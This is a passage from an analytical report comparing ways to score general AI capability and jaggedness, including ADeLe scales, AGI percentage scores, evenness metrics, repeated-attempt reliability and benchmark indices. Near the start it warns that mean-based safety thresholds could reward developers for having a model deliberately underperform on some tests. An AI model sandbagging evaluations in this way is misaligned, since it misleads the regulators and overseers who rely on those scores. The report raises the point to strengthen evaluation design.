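One weak ability lowers the geometric and harmonic means more than the arithmetic mean, which seems right if most real tasks need all four abilities. But a human user or another program can often make up for a single weakness, and then the arithmetic mean or the three-of-four rule better indicates what people could do with the model.

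The stricter harmonic and geometric means are also easier to cheat. If three domains are at 6, no score in the fourth can bring the arithmetic mean below 4.5. But a developer could stay under a threshold of 4 by keeping the fourth score below 2 with the harmonic mean, or below about 1.2 with the geometric mean. A safety rule that used either mean would give developers a reason to leave one ability undeveloped, or to have the model underperform on purpose in one set of tests. Burden and colleagues call for controlled test conditions to prevent deliberate underperformance, but no test conditions would remove the incentive to leave a real gap.

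They tried the three means on the 15 models from the ADeLe study, all of them now old. Six of the results are:

| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |

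The means barely differ, so Burden and colleagues suggest that the simplest one, the arithmetic mean, may be good enough. That conclusion depends on their choice of domains. Language models perform fairly evenly across these four domains, but adding long-term memory or navigation could make the means differ widely.

The threshold matters more, and the framework contradicts itself about it. It says 4.0 fits both regulators' expectations and people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose, and gives GPT-4o as an example that qualifies. But GPT-4o is below 4.0 on all three means, so a strict threshold would exclude it while admitting the much smaller distilled DeepSeek model. The framework doesn't explain this discrepancy. Scores may have been rounded to whole numbers, which would turn 3.90 into 4, or the intended threshold may have been 3.75, the next lower one in the experiment,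 which GPT-4o passes on every mean. GPT-4o might also pass a three-of-four rule, but the passage is about means. A threshold of 3.75 would fit the stated intention better. In any case, a gap of 0.1 would decide whether GPT-4o counted as general-purpose, and the scale is nowhere near that precise.

Counting passes brings back the problem of where one task ends and the next begins. The framework has four domains, but two of them have two scales each, and the experiment with pass marks counts all six scales separately. A model that is bad at both logical and quantitative reasoning fails one of the four domains but two of the six scales, so it would meet a requirement to pass three quarters of the domains but not three quarters of the scales.

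### What a level means in people

Each step up an ADeLe scale is supposed to mean that about a tenth as many people could answer the question, but the exact proportion at each level is unclear. Zhou and colleagues noticed that roughly 1 person in 100 could answer a level-3 knowledge question, and they extended this pattern to all the scales as a rule of thumb. Their formal definition of level 3 instead requires at least 95% of samples of 1,000 people to include someone who answers correctly, which works out at about 3 people in 1,000. Burden and colleagues take level 3 to mean 1 in 1,000.

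The Sally and Anne question doesn't fit any of these versions. Most five-year-olds can answer it, but it is rated level 4, and even under the most generous version only one person in 1,000 should be able to answer a question at that level. The levels may still put questions in roughly the right order, which is all the predictions need. But an ability of 4 shouldn't be taken to mean "better than 999 people in 1,000" until someone has checked the levels against real people, which Zhou and colleagues leave to future work.

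Burden and colleagues propose human norming, which means giving a few hundred questions per domain to people recruited online and then resetting the levels to match the share who succeed. They think a few dozen answers per question would be enough for questions that one person in 10 or one in 100 can answer. This is optimistic for the harder questions. If 1% of people can solve a problem, there is a 61% chance that none of 50 participants will, so the testers would have to pool many similar questions.

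At level 5, testers would need around 100,000 people to expect a single success. Burden and colleagues call this "clearly infeasible" and suggest alternatives. Testers could fit a curve to the middle levels and extend it upwards, or have language models pick out the hardest questions and show only those to experts. An expert solving a question shows that it is solvable, but reveals little about how rare the ability is. Extending the curve assumes that it keeps its shape where there is no data.

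Frontier models are now in this range. Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of descriptions for levels 5 to 10+, to be used only on questions already rated 5+. If a level-n question is one that 1 in 10^n people can solve, about 80 people in the world could solve a level-8 question, and level 10 would mean one person in 10 billion, which exceeds the world's population. The upper levels will need to be defined another way, such as by how long a team of experts would take.

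As with verbal levels, the result also depends on which people the AI is compared with. Burden and colleagues recommend screening participants by education and recording their background, but these steps don't determine which group to choose.

### The educated adult as a standard

A scale can avoid the problem of extreme difficulty by stopping at an ordinary human level. *A Definition of AGI* sets the top of its scale at the level of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities, worth up to 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI. Each ability is divided into narrower parts. General knowledge, for example, consists of commonsense, science, social science, history and culture, worth 2% each. One of the commonsense questions is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

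| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

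*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5's total as 58%, which may come from another version of the table. The published scores don't cover any model after GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used them in November 2026.

The definition specifies kinds of task but not which tests to use, so assessors can use the best tests available or judge the answers by hand. This protects the score from models that have memorised a fixed set of questions. But two assessors could test the same model differently and get different totals.

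Reynolds (2025) criticizes the equal weights in *From Checklists to Clusters*. He imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage. It gets 9 points for speed and loses only 10 for being unable to retain anything from one session to the next. Reynolds doubts that such a system is generally intelligent. He also objects that assessors test each system only once.

The geometric mean wouldn't solve this. GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage and GPT-4 scores zero on four abilities, so both would score zero overall, and GPT-5's thirty-point improvement over GPT-4 would disappear. Dropping abilities is no less arbitrary. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed not very informative for AI systems, although these two make up a fifth of the AGI score. Without them, GPT-5 would have 50 points out of 80, or 62.5%. Without memory storage, it would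 have 57 out of 90, or about 63%.

For safety thresholds, the ceiling on each ability's score is a bigger problem than the weights. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a model far better at mathematics would get the same 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they want to measure human-level cognition and exclude specialised professional skills. But most capability thresholds concern expert skills. A model could gain ten points by learning to remember its conversations, but none by improving from a biology student's knowledge of viruses to a leading virologist's.

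A human test also may not measure the same thing in a machine. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* against inferring human-like mechanisms from human-level results. Their main example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its makers considered it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. But on one important task, Da Pelo and colleagues got comparable results from ordinary language models given only information about how the task worked.

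In people, a good score on one memory test predicts good scores on others. A model might pass the same test by keeping the whole conversation in its input, then fail once the material no longer fits. *A Definition of AGI* tries to catch such workarounds by testing many narrow abilities separately. For a safety decision, how a model passes a test matters only if it changes what else the model can do. The best check is therefore whether the scores predict results on new tasks, which the ADeLe team tested with its ratings.

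### Machine raters and missing abilities

ADeLe would be impractical without a language model to rate the questions, since a person takes 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five members of the team rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people rating each question, and discussed the cases where they disagreed most. GPT-4o's average agreement with the final human ratings was 0.86, on an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement. The human raters' average agreement with each other before the discussion was 0.83.

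This is reassuring for ordinary questions but less so for the hardest ones, because some were beyond the human raters' knowledge. More capable models also seem to give better ratings. DeepSeek-V3, which is comparable to GPT-4o, reached 0.83, but a small Llama model reached only 0.74. GPT-4o may also misjudge questions that are too difficult for it, and it got 29% of the questions in the collection wrong. Newer models could redo the ratings, but old and new profiles would be comparable only if the new raters used the levels in the same way.

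The team also removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two language models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. This makes the data cleaner, but real work includes many questions with disputable answers, and models may be less predictable on those.

ADeLe's scales have no upper limit, but the difficulty of its questions does. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, answered 84% of the questions correctly, and its average of 5.33 across the four EU domains is an extrapolation beyond the highest level the questions distinguish. When fitting the curves, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume every model fails, and give it half of the total weight. This stops the curve from extending indefinitely, but it makes a strong model's score depend partly on that assumption. Unless someone adds much harder questions, the collection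 will saturate like any other benchmark.

ADeLe covers only text, and only about 300 of its questions were usable for measuring how well a model understands other minds. The EU framework's four domains leave out that ability, along with planning, memory and the five knowledge scales. The four domains may be acceptable for deciding whether a model is general-purpose, but they would be a poor basis for a safety threshold, because a long cyber operation requires planning, manipulation requires an understanding of other people, and building a biological weapon requires scientific knowledge. Two models with the same average across the four domains could differ greatly in all of these abilities.

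*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* notes that the AGI score leaves out six physical or sensory abilities in the human model, including touch and smell. This is a smaller gap for now, because a person can carry out physical tasks by following a model's instructions. None of the three methods measures what a model is inclined to do with its abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring these propensities too, and reuses ADeLe's question ratings.

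## Measuring how evenly a system performs

A capability profile gives the difficulty at which a system succeeds half the time, but two systems with the same halfway point can differ greatly in how predictable they are. Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty. One system, Step, solves every task up to level 5 and nothing harder. Another, Patchy, solves half the tasks at every level. Both solve 50% of the test. If we know how hard a new task is, we can predict whether Step will solve it, but Patchy has a 50% chance at any difficulty.

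The difference between them is evenness, or how little a system's performance varies across tasks of similar difficulty. Its opposite is jaggedness.

### Successes below a difficulty limit

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to put a number on this. They sort tasks by difficulty, work out how much a system's scores vary at each level, add up the results and take the inverse:

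γ = 1 ÷ Σ σ(h)², summed over the difficulty levels h = 1 to h_max

Here h_max is the highest level, and σ(h) is the standard deviation of the system's scores (from 0 to 1) on all tasks at level h, so σ(h)² is their variance. If each task is either passed or failed, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the share of tasks solved. It is 0 when the system solves all or none of the tasks at a level, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when it solves half.

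They call γ "generality", but it measures evenness, not breadth. In their example, a pocket calculator counts as general for multiplication if it can multiply any numbers short enough for its display, but not if it can multiply only even numbers, although it can do only arithmetic in either case.

Step has a variance of 0 at all ten levels, so its γ is infinite. Patchy has a variance of 0.25 at each level, which adds up to 2.5, so its γ is 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.4.

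However, the formula ignores which levels the system solves. A third system, Reverse, might fail everything up to level 5 and solve everything above it. That would be very strange, but its variance is also 0 at every level, so it gets the same infinite score as Step.

A later version, by Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, fixes this. It starts from the success curve ψ(h), which is the system's average score on tasks of difficulty h, and calculates four quantities:

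Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

H = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh ÷ Ψ

S = √((2H − Ψ) × Ψ)

Γ = 1 ÷ S

The integrals run from difficulty 0 upwards. Ψ is capability, the area under the curve. H is the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves. S is the spread, and Γ is the new evenness score. If a system solves everything up to some limit and nothing beyond, Ψ equals the limit and H is half of it, so the spread is 0. If the system instead fails some easier tasks and solves some harder ones, H rises and the spread grows.

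Since Γ can be infinite and depends on the units of difficulty, Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors also define a normalised score from −1 to 1. If q is the highest difficulty in the test, it can be calculated from

r = S² ÷ (Ψ × (q − Ψ)) − 1

by taking the square root of r's size and giving it the opposite sign to r. (The published formula takes the root of r itself, which has no real value when r is negative, so the sign has to be handled separately.) With each level one unit wide and q = 10, the three systems come out as follows:

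| | Step | Patchy | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2018 score, γ | infinite | 0.4 | infinite |
| Capability, Ψ | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Average difficulty of solved tasks, H | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Spread, S | 0 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 2021 score, Γ | infinite | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| Normalised score | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A system that solved everything up to level 8 would also have a spread of 0, so this measure, unlike Dhar and colleagues' formula, doesn't penalise a system for reaching higher levels.

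### People, rats and game-playing programs

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo applied the original metric to about 40 techniques for playing Atari video games and to 23 programs from a competition in which the games were new to the entrants. They wanted to know whether programs had become stronger by specialising in some games and neglecting others. The correlation between ability and evenness was close to zero in both collections (−0.16 and −0.03), which suggests that the programs had not.

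The 2021 study covered a much wider range of subjects:

| Subjects | Test | Average normalised score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 496 people | Collecting dots in a maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 48 people and 12 programs | Completing series of letters | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 10 rats | Remembering smells | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 53 orangutans | Physical problems | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| 23 AI systems and a human reference | Atari games | 0.88 | −0.01 |

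The tests and the ways of rating difficulty differ, so these numbers don't show that orangutans are more even than people. A low average means that difficulty, as measured in that test, is a poor predictor of who will succeed. With the rats, for example, the researchers measured difficulty by the number of smells to remember, but most rats did about equally well however many there were.

Comparisons within one test are more informative. Two of the programs that completed letter series looked for arithmetic progressions. They had high capability but performed less evenly than most people, because they solved some hard series that fitted this pattern and failed simple ones that didn't. An average score would not have shown this weakness.

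### What an evenness score leaves out

A very weak system can get a perfect score for evenness. One that solves every task up to level 2 and nothing harder is as even as Step. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo address this case by saying that evenness should be read together with ability. If two systems are perfectly even, the more capable one can do everything the other can. This is useful for setting a threshold, since a single test near the system's limit would show what it can do on all the easier tasks. But the guarantee holds only for perfect scores, and no real system is likely to get one on a varied set of tasks.

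Uneven systems with equal scores can also fail in different ways. Patchy might solve a random half of the tasks at each level, or it might solve all the chemistry tasks and none of the biology ones. Its success curve is flat at 50% in both cases, so its 2021 score is the same. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues consider it an advantage that their metric can detect specialisation without anyone having to divide the tasks into subjects. They are right, but a safety team would also need a capability profile to know which subject the system is good at.

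The most serious problem is the definition of difficulty. The 2018 study estimated difficulty from the programs' own results using item response theory, a statistical method that places tasks and test-takers on one scale. A game counted as hard if few programs reached human level at it. Adding new programs can therefore change an old program's evenness score even if that program hasn't changed. The study also had to exclude eight Atari games because either every program failed at them or every program succeeded. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that their scores depend on which programs are tested, and suggest anchoring the scale with reference programs of known strength or deriving difficulty from the tasks themselves.

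The 2021 study derived difficulty from the task itself where it could, but there can be several plausible ways to do this. One experiment used 419 programs that classify iris flowers by species. When the researchers rated a flower as difficult if its nearest neighbours in the data belonged to other species, more capable programs tended to be less even (a correlation of −0.32). When they instead counted how many yes-or-no questions it took to identify the flower, the correlation was 0.11, and a different program was the most even. For most practical work, such as drafting a contract or planning an experiment, there is no agreed measure of difficulty.

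### Jaggedness compared with people

Human performance offers a way around this. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, compare a model's score on each task with the scores of a human group:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ, limited to the range from −3 to 3

J = the standard deviation of z across all tasks

Here x is the model's score, μ is the human average and σ is the human standard deviation. The jaggedness index J is 0 if the model is ahead of or behind people by the same margin everywhere. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people therefore counts as perfectly smooth.

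They illustrate the calculation with two Google models and two tests, the AIME mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles:

| Model | z in mathematics | z in visual reasoning | Average z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

J fell by 0.6, which Morris and colleagues read as a sign that Gemini's abilities were becoming smoother. They present this as a demonstration of the method, but it also shows some of the method's weaknesses. The mathematics competition has only 15 questions, so even a perfect score gives a z of just 2.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already near that ceiling but had a lot of room to improve on the puzzles, so J was likely to fall regardless of any change in the model's actual mathematical ability. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have a J of 0.47 and look somewhat jagged.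 The example also uses experts as the human comparison group for mathematics but not for visual reasoning.

Morris and colleagues suggest that large changes in J could give early warning of safety problems. But the direction of the change would be hard to interpret. In their example, the model became smoother by losing a weakness, and a weakness may be all that prevents a model from completing a dangerous task. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* has the same limitation as a safety measure. Its score penalises uneven abilities by averaging over a range of formulas from the harmonic to the arithmetic mean, so it shows that a system is unbalanced but not which abilities are weak.

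It is fairly easy to learn how a system's performance varies between broad subjects. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) is about errors that are local and opaque, where a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) tries to isolate this kind of unevenness in strategy games. It describes each game by five features and fits a smooth surface that predicts how well a model will do from those features. For each game, it records the gap between the model's actual result and a prediction made without that game. Local jaggedness is then

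J = √(variance of the gaps − average squared measurement error)

or 0 if the difference is negative. A model that gets steadily worse as games become more complicated has a low score, because its weakness is predictable. A model that does well at one game and badly at a very similar one has a high score. The measure still has a lot of noise. Its standard deviation from one random draw of games to another is about 0.04, so a gap of less than roughly 0.1 between two models may be chance. As with difficulty, the result also depends on a human choice, in this case the five features. Variation that looks random might be predictable from a sixth.

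### Best and dependable performance

A model's performance can vary even on a single question, which it may answer correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this for 18 current models in *Humanity's First Exam*. Their 544 questions are meant to be easy for people. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and every model answered every question six times.

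The usual score is the chance that a single answer is correct. The researchers also calculated the chance that at least one of four answers is correct, which indicates what a model can do at its best, and the chance that all four are. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that all four are correct is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose 4 answers out of n. With five correct answers out of six, this is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. The strictest score multiplies these figures for the four questions in a family, so it is the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16. A model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family scores 96% on a single try but only 33% on the strictest measure.

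| Model | Single try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models got 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. Some of that drop is arithmetic, because small error rates add up over 16 tries. GPT-6.2 Astra gets all 16 right 92% of the time because its errors are concentrated on a few questions. If they were spread at random, that figure would be about 70%.

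Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, since nearly every model gets at least one answer right in nearly every family. This test is lenient, because a model can pass it without ever solving three of the four questions in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra's best and dependable performance on the same question differ by only 0.4 points, and most of its remaining failures are on questions it gets wrong every time. Smaller models are erratic. GPT-6 Luna gets at least one of four answers right on 85% of questions, but all four right on only 61%.

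About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging an arrow's direction. More reasoning hardly helps with these errors. When the researchers reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort, its score on the strictest measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for vision tasks.

People had the opposite pattern. In the original pool of 315 questions, the human testers were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following tasks (76%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. The choice of difficulty scale therefore matters even more. Ranking these categories by how hard people find them would make the models look rather like Reverse, while ranking them by the models' own results would make the same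 models look fairly even. The reversal may be less extreme in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had failed.

Because of that selection, the exam also can't show how often models fail at everyday tasks. It doesn't show that models are less dependable than people, either. Individual testers answered 91% of the original questions in the exam correctly, which is below the best models' scores on a single try. The testers were not asked to answer the variants or repeat the questions. If their errors were independent, a person with 91% accuracy would get four different questions all right only about 68% of the time.

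Whether a model's best performance or its dependable performance matters more depends on the threat. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a working attack on a piece of software, and the attacker can check each attempt safely. In 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, so an unreliable model may still be dangerous. But a model that replaces a research team has to complete long projects in which nobody checks every step. With 99% reliability per step and no chance to correct mistakes, it would complete 100 steps only 37% of the time. Reliability seems to be improving more slowly than accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that AI agents' consistency from one run to the next had lagged behind their gains in average performance.

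## Reducing many benchmarks to one index

Describing a model's abilities and how reliably it uses them takes many numbers, which makes it hard to compare models released years apart. A general-capability index gives each model a single number, computed from its results on many benchmarks. This only makes sense if most benchmarks rank models similarly, which they do. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation is 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. It is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds.

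People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, but less consistently. The correlations between human tests average about 0.45 to 0.50, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024).

### One factor or several?

Principal component analysis shows how much of this agreement one number can capture. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model, called the first component, and calculates what share of all the variation this sum accounts for. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the share is

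(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

For 12 unrelated benchmarks, the first principal component explains 1 ÷ 12, or 8%, of the variance. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.73, it explains (1 + 11 × 0.73) ÷ 12, or 75%. Factor analysis is a related method that sets aside the variation specific to each test, so its percentages are not strictly comparable.

The first studies of language models disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell and others found three in 2023, using 29 models and 27 tasks, as Zhu recounts in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). In 2024, Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor in a much larger sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* and Zhu's own analysis also found one.

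| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Zhu's 96 "models" include some that are the same model at different reasoning settings.

Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from models improving over time. Almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, so a sample that covers many years makes benchmarks look more alike than they are. When *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* removes the time trend, the first component's share drops from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the main factor's share fell by about 15 percentage points. One factor still dominates in both analyses after the adjustment.

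Some evidence also suggests that one factor isn't enough. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and found a strong general factor that grows with model size. But a statistical model with only that factor predicted held-out answers less well (an AUROC of 0.90) than one that also had a separate factor for each benchmark (0.95). Some abilities also seemed to trade off, as several training practices that improved instruction following were associated with worse results on a test of reasoning about long stories.

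Hardy and colleagues also found that ranking models by the general factor changed which ones were at the very top. Only one model from the top 1% of the original leaderboard stayed in the top 1%, although about 90% stayed in the top tenth. That is good enough for separating strong models from weak ones, but safety thresholds mostly concern the few models at the very top.

Using the standard statistical rules, Zhu found only one factor behind the scores on twelve benchmarks. But when he hid the scores on one benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, three factors usually worked slightly better than one. One factor did better when he used prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data less well overall. One number therefore seems to capture most, but not all, of what these benchmarks measure.

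*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* makes the bolder claim that the general factor is breaking up as developers specialise. The first component's share of the variance peaked at 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 and fell to 64% for those released from September 2024. However, the last group has only four models, and even random scores would produce a large first component in a sample that small. The paper also reports that the remaining correlations between its five benchmarks average −0.24 once the general factor is removed. If that factor weights the benchmarks about equally, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, which forces the average correlation to about −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25. The pattern of the correlations is more informative than their average, since hard mathematics still correlates with science, and simple arithmetic with programming.

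### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An index can't simply average a model's scores, because different models take different tests. A new model tested only on hard benchmarks would look worse than an old one tested only on easy ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations. To put them all on one scale, they used a method similar to item response theory, and Epoch AI now uses their approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The formula is

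expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the same S-shaped curve as in ADeLe, so a model should score 50% when C equals D. But ADeLe's difficulty levels come from what each question requires, while the ECI estimates difficulty from the models' results and treats each benchmark as a single item.

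The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the ARC-AGI puzzles and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model needs to gain about 13 points of capability to raise its ARC-AGI score from 20% to 80%, and about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML.

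The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Suppose two models stand at those fixed points, A at 130 and B at 150, and have these results:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
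| Model A | 88% | 27% |
| Model B | Not tested | 73% |

Rearranging the formula gives

α × (C − D) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the score. On the hard benchmark, the right-hand side is ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) = 0.99 for B and −0.99 for A. The two models are equally far from the benchmark's difficulty, so it must be 140, and the slope is 0.99 ÷ 10, or about 0.1.

On the easy benchmark, the result for A is ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) = 1.99. One score isn't enough to estimate a slope, so we assume this benchmark's slope is also 0.1. A is then about 20 points above the easy benchmark, which has a difficulty of 110. B has never taken this benchmark but is 40 points above it, so B's expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.1 × 40)), or 98%. A's results connect the two benchmarks, and with enough such connections the method can compare models that have no test in common.

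Real scores never fit this neatly, so software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues looked for the values that minimized the squared errors. Epoch AI has since switched to a Bayesian method, which also gives a range of plausible values for each model. By June 2026, the index covered 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The index predicts individual scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It also doesn't depend much on the choice of tests. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with an index built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Years of general progress will have raised this correlation too, but it would be much lower if the two indexes measured unrelated things.

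Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty makes it count about twice as much in the index, though the questions and answers are the same. Lists of tasks have the same weakness. The index also tends to overrate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Most models score close to zero on them, where the curve is almost flat and the scores contain little information.

### A few benchmarks and a cut-off

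Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren wrote *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) for the Joint Research Centre, to help identify models with what the EU's AI Act calls high-impact capabilities. They wanted a simpler approach that a regulator could apply.

Their method starts with a table of scores for more than 30 models. For each benchmark, the regulator subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, so that all benchmarks have the same spread. Principal component analysis then supplies a weight for each benchmark. For four well-known tests, the weights are:

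| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | Difficult science | 3.27 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 2.60 |
| MATH-level-5 | Competition mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | 1.98 |

The regulator calculates a model's index by multiplying each score (from 0 to 1) by its weight, adding up the results and subtracting 5.25. Benchmarks on which models' scores are closer together get larger weights, because each point there is a bigger step relative to other models. The weights don't reflect anyone's opinion of how important the subjects are. In a simplified version that rescales every benchmark to run from 0 to 1, the four weights are almost equal.

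The cut-off is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an illustration, which gives a cut-off of 0.99. Full marks on all four tests give 4.90, so the formula will stop distinguishing between models as the tests saturate. They therefore recommend revising the benchmarks and the cut-off every six months, which makes scores from different versions hard to compare.

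To save effort on weak models, a developer would test in stages. The assessment would end early if a model scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro, or below both 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. These cutoffs are illustrative, but stages like these change which models the rule covers.

### Level is not breadth

An index measures a model's level along the dimension that the benchmarks share. It doesn't measure how many kinds of task the model can do. Take two imaginary models and the four-test formula:

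| | All-rounder | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 65% | 51% |
| GPQA-diamond | 65% | 37% |
| MATH-level-5 | 65% | 95% |
| HumanEval | 65% | 95% |
| Index | 1.35 | 1.35 |

The all-rounder and the specialist are both above the cut-off of 0.99, and the index does not distinguish them. Which is broader again depends on the required level. The all-rounder reaches 60% on four tests and the specialist on two, but only the specialist reaches 90% on any.

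The staged procedure does distinguish them, but worryingly, it never tests the specialist on mathematics or programming, where the specialist is nearly perfect. The assessment ends before those tests because the specialist scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro.

Residuals, the gaps between a model's actual scores and those its index predicts, can reveal the difference. Suppose a typical model with an index of 1.35 scores 65% on all four tests. The all-rounder's residuals are all zero. The specialist's are −14, −28, +30 and +30 points, which cancel out once the formula weights them. A second number could record the contrast, such as the average for mathematics and programming minus the average for knowledge and science. This is 0 for the all-rounder and 95 − 44 = 51 for the specialist.

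Ho and colleagues found such residuals in real models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. The researchers take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimised for different things.

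Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at the same pattern across the whole collection. The first component accounts for about half of the variation, less than in the studies with fewer benchmarks. This may be because the collection is more varied, and because the analysis had to fill in many missing scores from those of similar models. All the benchmarks with large weights in this component have positive ones. A second component is only borderline significant, but its weights form a recognisable pattern:

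| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| VPCT | Visual physics | −0.28 |
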